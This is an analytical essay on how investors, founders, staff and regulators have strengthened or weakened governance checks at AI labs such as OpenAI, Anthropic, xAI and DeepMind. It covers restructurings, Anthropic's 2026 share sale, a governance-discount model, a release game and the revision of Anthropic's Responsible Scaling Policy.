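Until 2025, OpenAI capped the profit that investors could receive, and anything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the terms let investors in that round ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit structure within two years.

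In spring 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due at once and $30 billion due in December. If OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, SoftBank and its partners could cut the December payment to $10 billion, withholding half of the total.

OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank paid the rest in December. The restructuring removed the cap on profits, giving investors an ordinary claim on them, but the foundation kept its power over the board and could still overrule management. Fried and Reiter note that the foundation also holds a veto over major transactions.

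Investors might have won more if two attorneys general had not also had a say. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried describes the result as the best OpenAI could have done given its constraints, including its need for funds. The episode is good evidence that investors can force a lab to change its legal form, but weaker evidence that they insist on removing outside checks, since SoftBank paid in full for a company that still had one.

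### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that the company increased the number to 980 million and set the price at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. The banks running the sale then exercised an option to buy another 147 million shares. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering came to $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and selling shareholders received the rest. Trading began on November 19.

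AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately at the same price. After fees, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales. Not all of this was additional money. Zinner points out that Google's purchase of about $10 billion and AMD's of $2.5 billion reduced the financing they had already promised by the same amounts.

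On the first page of its prospectus, Anthropic calls its governance structure "novel" and tells buyers about the trust, the founders' votes and the directors' duty to weigh interests besides profit. The prospectus also has a group of risk factors about governance. Elsewhere in the risk factors, Anthropic warns that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

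Mowshowitz reads the filing as an admission that Anthropic does not fully maximize profit, but thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and tries to sound as normal as possible. Buyers may therefore have paid $83 because they expected the trust to cost them very little. If so, the sale shows that investors will fund a lab with a check in its charter, but does not show whether they would still do so if its overseers used that check.

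A month before its listing, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. At the offering price, 5% of the company was worth about $75 billion. This gave investors who were unwilling to give up any profit for the mission a reason to stay away, but demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the number of shares.

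Staged financing continued at Anthropic after the listing, because its suppliers still provide money under conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Such a target can weaken a check without mentioning governance. If the directors chosen by the trustees delayed a model and revenue fell below the target, Anthropic could lose funding while it was also losing sales. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

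Founder-controlled rivals have also turned to investors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, though Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, reports that Anthropic's share sale was larger. In October, Meta was reportedly considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI. Meta and Google can also spend their advertising profits on AI, so their labs depend less on investors than Anthropic or OpenAI does.

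### The governance discount

A governance discount is the amount by which investors mark down a share because of who controls the company. Suppose investors think there is a one-in-five chance that a lab's overseers will someday destroy half its value. Their expected loss is 10%, so they will pay $90 for a share they would otherwise buy for $100.

The existing owners bear the discount when the lab issues new shares. Suppose the lab has 1 billion shares and needs $25 billion. At $100 a share it sells 250 million new ones, and the existing owners keep 80% of the company. At $90 it must sell about 278 million, and they keep 78.3%. If the fears are mistaken and the lab is worth $125 billion after the sale, the discount has transferred about $2.2 billion from the old owners to the new ones.

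The same lab might raise its $25 billion in a slump or a boom:

| Market | Price without a discount | Existing owners keep, at that price | Existing owners keep, at 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | $40 | 61.5% | 59.0% |
| Ordinary | $100 | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| Boom | $150 | 85.7% | 84.4% |

In a boom, owners who accept the discount still keep more of the company than they would have by selling shares at full price in an ordinary market. They have little reason to complain about the trust, and nobody sees the $150 a share would have sold for without it. In a slump, the discount reduces their stake by almost twice as much as in a boom.

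Anthropic's valuation rose 55%, from $965 billion in May 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November, and a rise that large could easily mask a 10% discount. One strategist quoted in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) called the offering the largest in history and "late in the A.I. cycle."

Even a 10% discount because of the trust would have cost Anthropic's owners little. If the shares would have fetched about $92 without the trust, Anthropic sold roughly 142 million more of them than it needed to, which is less than 1% of the company. A lower price would also have meant more shares for the suppliers, who had committed a fixed $26.0 billion. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that this sum would have bought 38 million more shares at $74, the middle of the original price range, than it did at $83.

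A discount of this size would not starve a lab of capital. The steadier of the two hypothetical labs compared earlier could start with over a third less capital before it became as likely to fail as its rival. A lab that sold the same number of shares at a 10% discount would raise only 10% less.

### Whether anyone can measure it

Analysts treated Anthropic's governance as a financial risk. Before the company published its filing, PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies for investors, gave governance a score of 8.0 with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5, the widest of any item on its scorecard. PitchBook's analysts did not yet know whether the founders would have control or whether the trust would keep its status. The filing settled both questions, along with many others about revenue and spending, so nobody can tell how much either answer moved the price.

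The private sale offers a cleaner comparison. The suppliers' shares have the same claim on profits as the public's shares but carry no general vote, and both sold for $83. Buyers therefore seem to have put no value on the vote, which makes sense when the founders can outvote all of them. But the suppliers also had business reasons to invest, and their shares generally gain a vote if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The comparison also concerns only founder control, so it is not evidence about the trust.

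To isolate the trust's effect, an analyst would need a similar company with founder control and no trust. SpaceX has that structure, but it also launches rockets and sells satellite internet service. OpenAI's business is more similar, but it has its own outside check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest, reduced target for a private valuation at $1.25 trillion. ABC News notes that other publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller. They also don't need comparable amounts of capital.

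Investors' stated reasons don't help much either. ABC News reports that shareholders generally dislike the public benefit form because it gives the board more power. But Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that Anthropic's valuation was "too rich for our tastes," citing uncertainty about its competitive advantages and the size of its market.

The share price might show an effect later if the trust does something unexpected, but the effect would have to be large to stand out from other price movements. Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading. They lost nearly as much that day as the whole hypothetical discount, although nobody had changed the company's charter. And if the trust replaced a director, the price would respond both to that decision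 and to the trust's power to make others like it.

Founders' choices also provide indirect evidence. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to start their own AI companies, did not give either company mission guardians. The founders may have expected investors to offer worse terms to a company that had them. They may also have decided, after seeing OpenAI's board crisis from the inside, not to give anyone that power over them.

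### The power to end a trust as a price for capital

Investors who worry about overseers can ask for a way to remove them instead of asking for a lower share price. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's designers wanted to commit the company to safety while still letting it earn profits for investors. The 2023 design let stockholders end the trust, which served the profit aim but somewhat weakened the commitment to safety.

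Fried told Gioino that the switch makes the arrangement workable. Trustees do not want to lose their positions, so Fried expects them to back off from any plan that investors strongly oppose, which would make investors less likely to suffer a sudden loss like Unilever's. But Fried and Reiter accept that the switch also makes the trustees more likely to do too little for the mission. It would weaken them most when a safety measure was very expensive, which is when the public would most need them to insist on it.

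In the invented example, suppose a kill switch cuts the chance of a ruinous decision from one in five to one in ten. The discount falls from 10% to 5%, and in an ordinary market the existing owners keep 79.2% of the company instead of 78.3%. They keep that extra 0.9% or so by giving up part of the trustees' independence. The trustees may also abandon decisions that would have hurt investors but protected the public, and no investor will pay the lab extra for such decisions.

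If Anthropic accepted the kill switch to raise capital, investors no longer seem to have held that power by 2026. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together now hold the power to overrule the trust. KSL describes other ways the company has insulated itself from investors. For example, once the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will not be able to replace all their elected directors at one meeting.

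Anthropic therefore raised far more money than before while giving investors less power over its overseers. Staged financing should produce the opposite if investors have the stronger bargaining position, so the most likely explanation is that they did not have it in the autumn of 2026. Investors may also have thought it was safe to let the founders control the switch, since the founders own shares and would suffer from a ruinous decision too.

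If money runs short, a large investor, even one without a vote, could offer new funds on condition that the founders and employees use their votes to weaken the trust.

### What scarce capital would show

If investors penalize checks, the penalty should be easier to see after AI valuations have fallen. Checked labs would have to sell shares at a lower price, relative to their revenue and growth, than founder-controlled labs did, and their overseers would lose powers around the time new money arrived. If checked labs raised money on similar terms and their overseers kept their powers, the case that investors select against checks would be much weaker, especially if those overseers had recently forced an expensive decision.

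The most direct evidence would be two offers to the same lab, one conditional on weakening the check. The difference in price would be the discount for keeping the check. Investors and labs rarely publish such offers, though a lawsuit might reveal them.

A slump would also give misleading evidence about whether investors penalize checked governance. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably suffer more than Meta and Google DeepMind even if investors cared nothing about governance, because they have no advertising business to fall back on. xAI would be a better comparison, since SpaceX has no advertising business of that size and has also turned to public investors.

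Anthropic may not provide the evidence soon, because it could get through a short slump without raising more money. It has about $248 billion, made up of the $131 billion it already held and $117 billion from its share sales, and Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. It could not do so in a long slump, because its commitments for later years are far larger and it is relying on growing revenue to meet them.

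OpenAI may face the test first. It has lowered its valuation target and has not yet sold shares to the public. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure kept it from listing at a reasonable valuation, the company might go back to the attorneys general and ask them to change the 2025 agreement.

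## How labs lose their checks without going out of business

If OpenAI asked the attorneys general for looser terms, it would be attempting another conversion. Its business has kept growing through several fights over its checks since 2019. None of the five labs compared earlier has closed. Where checks weakened, the cause was founders, owners, investors or staff acting against them, or overseers not using their powers. But these labs are the industry's leaders, so the comparison could not have included a lab ruined by its checks.

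### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and it aimed to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." It had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. The directors soon decided that donations would not pay for their plans. In 2019 they moved the business and its staff into a for-profit company so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Fried and Reiter note that the phrase about financial return disappeared from the mission statement in the same reorganization.

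The nonprofit's directors kept full control of the new company, and only a minority of them could have a financial interest in it. The company warned investors in writing that they might lose everything and would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation." It capped their profits at no more than 100 times their investment.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calculates that a cap on Microsoft's returns of 100 times its eventual $13 billion investment in OpenAI would have been $1.3 trillion. The cap would therefore have affected Microsoft only if OpenAI became one of the world's largest companies. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, when Microsoft's stake was still worth a small fraction of that amount.

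The 2019 change left the directors' legal powers intact but gave other people reasons to resist the use of those powers. Until then, nobody owned shares that could lose value if the directors dismissed the chief executive. By 2023, Microsoft owned 49% of the company, and employees and venture capital funds had stakes too.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest.

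The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that the directors also thought Altman was selling products too hastily, and that they learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety.

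Microsoft learned of the decision moments before the public did. It publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI but joined Thrive Capital and other investors in privately pressing the board to take Altman back. On November 19 the board replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. The next day, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he regretted helping to remove Altman.

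Microsoft supplied the computers that OpenAI ran on. Earlier that year, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

Employees had money at stake as well as their jobs. They had rarely had a chance to sell their shares, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that during the crisis investors were backing out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. After Altman returned, a sale to Thrive went ahead, closing in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. If the number of shares had not changed, a $1 million stake at the earlier valuation would have grown to about $2.8 million.

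Only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman stayed on the board. The new directors came mostly from senior posts in government and the technology industry. They had the same legal powers as the old board, but they knew that most of the directors who last used those powers had lost their seats.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The nonprofit would receive a "significant" stake in return. OpenAI argued that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Investors had also made their funding that autumn conditional on a new structure.

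Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, and coordinated it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Former OpenAI employees and other charities petitioned both officials to block the plan, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2025, an investor group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. Altman rejected the bid, but it may have raised the price OpenAI would have had to pay the nonprofit for giving up control.

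OpenAI reversed course in May. In a letter to employees quoted in Value the Markets' *OpenAI reverses course*, Altman wrote that the nonprofit would stay in control, and that OpenAI had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general. Altman also conceded that a "fully normal company" might raise money more easily. OpenAI kept defending the rest of its plan. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta ten days after the reversal, accused a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations of "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

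The attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object to the revised plan, after winning what Not For Private Gain counted as 20 concessions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings had hired an investment bank to analyze the transaction, partly to make sure the nonprofit got a fair deal. Microsoft received 27% of the new corporation. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. Microsoft therefore lost one source of formal power over OpenAI but remained a very large supplier.

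The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms the nonprofit's control of the board and requires the company to get the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or issue other shares that can elect directors. According to the memorandum, the safety committee already had the power to halt a release, but OpenAI promised to put the committee's right of approval into a contract and to warn California before materially changing the committee's authority. Before that promise, the board might have weakened the committee without any outsider knowing.

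CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the agreement was full of holes. Musk's lawyer, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct." Still, the agreement left the nonprofit with roughly the control it had held since 2019, so it kept the check that OpenAI's 2024 proposal would have removed.

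### xAI, DeepMind and Anthropic's empty seats

In 2023, Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder, the law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI. xAI didn't announce the change, and a year later Fortune still listed it among the AI companies that had chosen the form. Nobody could overrule Musk before or after the change, so xAI gave up a duty to account for its social impact rather than a full check on his power.

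DeepMind's managers sought more autonomy from Google and failed to get it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofits. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. Independence would have freed DeepMind's leaders from Google's executives, but whether the leaders' power was still checked would have depended on who could overrule them.

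Anthropic's trust seems to have left some of its power to elect directors unused for months, and possibly for more than a year, even though nobody had changed the rules. The company's 2024 charter gave the trust the right to elect three of five directors eight months after the company had raised a total of $6 billion, or in May 2027 if that came sooner. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* estimated that the trust would gain this right in 2025 at the latest, but Anthropic didn't announce a majority of trust appointees until April 2026. By early 2025, two of the five original trustees had also stepped down without being replaced.

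### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. Their explanation assumes that shareholders care about the harm a company does only to the extent that they feel responsible for it.

Suppose an investor owns $10,000 of shares in a company that refuses profitable but harmful business. A bidder who would accept that business offers $12,000 for the shares. The investor would give up $5,000 to avoid causing the harm, so they would refuse the offer if their decision alone determined the outcome. But if their shares have a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding it, they would give up only $5 to avoid that risk, so they sell and gain $2,000. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder takes over the company. Managers who foresee this accept the harmful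 business themselves, to keep the share price up and the bidder away. Hart and Zingales add that directors tend to believe they have a legal duty to maximize shareholder value, which pushes them toward accepting such business even without a bidder.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders of this kind but not against a greater danger, "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who own large claims on future profits and whom the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder can only sell or vote, whereas OpenAI's engineers could stop the work by leaving and Microsoft could stop it by withdrawing its servers.

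Startups have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay scarce workers and suppliers partly in shares, which makes them superstakeholders. Owning shares changes how they view risk. Suppose a decision has an even chance of tripling a lab's value or closing it. An engineer on a fixed salary gains nothing if it succeeds and loses a job if it fails. A colleague with $4 million in shares would have $6 million on average after the gamble, and skilled AI developers can easily find other jobs if the lab closes. The salaried engineer might welcome a board that blocked the decision, while the colleague has a reason to fight that board.

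This explanation fits the 2023 crisis well, although the chapter concedes that it can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI. It fits later events less well. The chapter, published in March 2025, concluded that drift might be inevitable. Two months later, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control, even though its staff and Microsoft still had large financial interests in the company. Public officials had intervened, and neither shareholders nor superstakeholders could overrule them. The chapter had advised citizens who take AI's dangers seriously not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

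### Whether OpenAI's board was weak or rash

Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson from the crisis. They think the directors used their power destructively because they answered to nobody and had no financial reason for restraint. The directors risked wiping out the investors and did not get the safer company they wanted. Altman returned, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left, some to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. Fried and Reiter see the same two failures at Ben & Jerry's.

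The directors' conduct partly supports this reading. They gave Microsoft, their most important supplier, almost no warning, surprised their staff and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. A board that had waited until the share sale closed, published its evidence and secured Microsoft's support might have kept Altman out. But Microsoft might have warned Altman if the directors had consulted it. And if a board can act only with its largest investor's consent, it cannot block decisions that the investor favors.

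The two readings differ on whether a more careful board would have won. It would have if the directors had a working check and misused it, but not if the growth of outside stakes after 2019 had already disabled that check. One episode cannot settle this, but the independent review's finding makes the second reading more plausible. Ordinary boards regularly dismiss chief executives they no longer trust. If OpenAI's directors could not do even that, they would probably have had more trouble stopping a lucrative product on safety grounds.

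The remedy depends on which reading is correct. A lab with weak overseers needs to reduce the leverage of its staff and suppliers, but if the overseers are rash, someone needs the power to remove them.

### How much of this was competition

Competition for money, staff or customers does not explain all of these episodes equally well.

| Episode | Who acted against the check | Evidence of competitive pressure |
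|---|---|---|
| OpenAI creates a for-profit arm, 2019 | The nonprofit's own directors | Strong: donations could not pay for the research |
| DeepMind fails to gain independence, 2021 | Alphabet | Little: the owner simply refused |
| OpenAI's board reverses Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Staff, Microsoft and other investors | Mixed: a rival employer made the staff's threat credible |
| xAI drops its benefit status, 2024 | Musk | Little: the status did not restrict who ran the company |
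| OpenAI tries to end nonprofit control, 2024–25 | Management, under pressure from investors | Strong: investors attached conditions to their money |

Even in the strong cases, competition may not have caused the change, because leaders who want to be free of their overseers have a reason to blame it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* asks whether OpenAI's founders were ever committed to safe development, and finds no easy answer. The Price equation does not separate a change that investors forced from one that a founder wanted.

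Anthropic needed money on a similar scale to OpenAI and kept its trust, so the need for capital does not by itself force a lab to give up outside overseers. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had not capped its investors' profits. Since SoftBank paid in full once OpenAI's cap was gone, investors in both labs seem to have objected more strongly to a limit on their returns than to overseers who might someday reduce those returns.

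xAI's decision looks more like founder preference. It disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion while it was still a benefit corporation, so it evidently did not think that the status would keep investors away. Musk wanted the status in 2023 and no longer wanted it in 2024, and nobody else had to agree.

The 2023 crisis also involved bad design. OpenAI gave its directors the right to dismiss the chief executive but gave shares to the people who could undo the dismissal. Competition was partly responsible for that design too, because other companies were bidding for the same engineers. A lab that paid only salaries might have had a stronger board but a weaker research team.

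### What slows conversion

Charity law protected the check on OpenAI by letting people outside the company enforce it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, even if the nonprofit was incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy two officials whose wealth did not depend on its share price.

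Anthropic was never a charity, and its trust has weaker protection. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the original design let the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders sue the trustees. Stockholders might sue trustees who damaged the company, but they would be unlikely to sue them for letting it release a dangerous and profitable model.

Under California's agreement with OpenAI, the nonprofit must also give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing.

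These terms have gaps. The right to notice doesn't let the attorney general block a change, so the state might have to go to court to stop one. Three weeks' notice is also very short compared with the first review, which took more than a year. The nonprofit's board can choose to surrender the special shares that give it control of the company. The two agreements require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so most of the people making that choice could also be directors of the company.

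Even an imperfect barrier to removing a check can make the check last much longer. Suppose a lab's leaders have a 20% chance of trying to remove a check in any year. If 80% of attempts succeed, the check has a 16% chance of ending each year and an even chance of lasting about four years. If officials reduce the success rate to 30%, the yearly risk falls to 6%, and the check has an even chance of lasting about 11 years.

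Rules that require several groups to agree can have a similar effect if those groups want different things. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees must act together to overrule the trust. If each group independently supported this half the time, both would agree only a quarter of the time. But both own shares, so the same costly decision by the trustees could turn both against the trust. If the two groups always agreed, requiring the employees' consent would add no protection. An attorney general, who gains nothing from a higher share price, is more likely than the employees to disagree with the founders.

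Founders who want a check can protect it from investors. Hart and Zingales recommend that such founders write social commitments into the charter, keep shares with extra votes or install a board like a charitable foundation's. All of these measures move power away from ordinary shareholders. If that power goes to the founders, the check depends on their continued support, which may be hard to judge until the check works against their interests.

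*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests making conversion expensive for the people likely to demand it. A lab could grant employees more shares if it met its safety goals over about three years, and fewer if it had accidents. It could also sell cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would shrink everyone else's stake. The chapter acknowledges that someone has to measure safety, and that an outside body such as Anthropic's trust would be more trustworthy than a board that might drift. It also acknowledges that some dangers may take much longer than three years to appear, and that few investors may want to buy the debt.

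A check still slows the growth of a lab that cannot convert. In the earlier example, the checked lab grows by 100% a year and its rival by 120%. If a barrier to conversion preserved the check for 11 years, the ratio of the lab's size to its rival's would fall to about 35% of its starting value.

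## How rivals' conduct changes what a checked lab does

A lab can keep a check for 11 years without falling behind its rivals. Its overseers can keep all their powers and still approve the same releases that rivals would make. In that case the charter stays the same, every director keeps their seat, and the lab grows as fast as an unchecked one. Even independent overseers who care about safety may act this way, because delaying a release protects the public less when rivals release similar models anyway.

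### How competition spreads condemned conduct

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. He assumed that firms' owners want to behave well, but that good behavior costs money and they buy less of it as they get poorer. Suppose a shoe manufacturer refuses to hire children and a competitor starts hiring them. The competitor's costs fall and it cuts its prices, which reduces the first manufacturer's income. That manufacturer's owner may then hire children too, because he has less money to act on his moral views, even though the views haven't changed. If the market leaves no profit to spare, he must either hire children or close.

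Shleifer gave similar accounts of bribery, executives' pay and the commercial ventures of universities. His account of misleading earnings reports is closest to the situation of AI labs. During the technology bubble, many young firms paid their running costs by selling shares. Firms that exaggerated their earnings could sell shares at higher prices, so honest firms paid more for capital, and some might not have survived. A lab that releases its models late could also pay more for capital, even if investors don't object to its trust.

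Shleifer argues that moral persuasion works best on firms with profits to spare. Protesters could influence Nike because its brand earned it extra profit, but they had little hope of influencing its competitors' anonymous subcontractors. Anthropic has some money to spare from its share sales, but its spending commitments are much larger than that cash, so it could afford one costly delay more easily than repeated delays.

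Shleifer still thought competition was probably good for ethics in the long run. It makes societies richer, and richer societies do more to support decent conduct, through both their laws and their purchases. Their moral views also tend to become less tribal. The history of child labor fits this argument, since developed countries now ban it. But the argument depends on a society being able to wait for these changes, so it is less reassuring if the harm is irreversible.

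Tougher competition may not make firms behave worse, even in the short run. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) point out in *The Morality of Markets* that it lowers the profit on each sale, so a firm gives up less when it loses a customer. Suppose a safeguard makes a firm lose 5 million sales, each worth $20 in profit. If fiercer competition doubles the lost sales and halves the profit on each, the safeguard still costs the firm $100 million.

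The two effects cancel out only if firms can change their prices and the cost of behaving well rises in step with output. Nonprofits and unusually ethical firms are an exception, because when competition leaves them barely breaking even, they have to copy less ethical rivals to stay solvent. AI labs may be an exception too, because a lab that loses sales has less money to train its next model.

### A release game

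Suppose two labs have each finished a model that could help an amateur attack a power grid. Each can release its model now or spend two months on a fix. If both release, each earns $10 billion and the public suffers an expected $16 billion of harm, half from each model. If both wait, each earns $9 billion and the fix prevents the harm. If only one waits, it loses customers and earns $4 billion, while the other earns $14 billion. The public still suffers an expected $14 billion of harm, because three-quarters of the harmful use that the waiting lab's model would have enabled moves to its rival's model.

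A board that cared equally about its lab's profit and the public might subtract one from the other:

| Outcome ($ billions) | This lab's profit | Harm to the public | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs release | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Only the rival releases | 4 | 14 | −10 |
| Only this lab releases | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Both labs wait | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The board does better by releasing if the rival releases (−6 instead of −10) and by waiting if the rival waits (9 instead of 0). The same directors could therefore approve or refuse the same model, depending on what they expected the rival to do. With these payoffs, they would wait if they thought the rival was at least 31% likely to wait.

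A board that counted only profit would release in either case. When a checked lab faces a rival with such a board, both release, and an observer cannot tell from their conduct which one has a check. Two checked labs could also both release if neither trusted the other to wait.

The directors would wait alone if less than a quarter of the harmful use moved to the rival, or if they counted a dollar of public harm as more than three dollars of profit. Few boards with outside investors are likely to give public harm that much weight, so their decision depends heavily on how much harm moves to rivals.

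### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic reasoned in much the same way in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The policy, which dates from 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards they required. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

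Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason for the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quoted one executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

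In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that was not strong evidence that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out by the time the trials finished. Anthropic also said that politicians had become less interested in regulating AI, and that some safeguards might be impossible for any single company to put in place. The research institute RAND had judged that its highest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible."

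Anthropic's old policy promised strong safeguards, but Williams and Freund note that a footnote let the company lower them if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises less and will do more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, against which it would grade itself, and a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund first criticized the change but came to see it more favorably, because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still worried that governments would lose the credible warning a pause would have given them, that other labs might use the change as an excuse to weaken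 their own policies, and that Anthropic would largely be marking its own work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives labs a reason to loosen their commitments again.

The trust did not prevent the change, and Anthropic did not say in its announcement what the trustees thought of it. Trust appointees did not yet hold a majority of the board. Under version 3.0, the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the trust, so the trustees cannot veto them.

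The new version did give the trustees a more direct power over releases. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to existing risks, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This rule would apply to the board in the game, which releases for that reason. But the board can amend the policy, so this power is less secure than the trust's right to choose directors.

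### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company." The signatories include Oliver Hart, one of the economists who made the amoral drift argument, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures six days after publication.

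Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the organizers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, weakening its policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, had said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to Fortune (2026).

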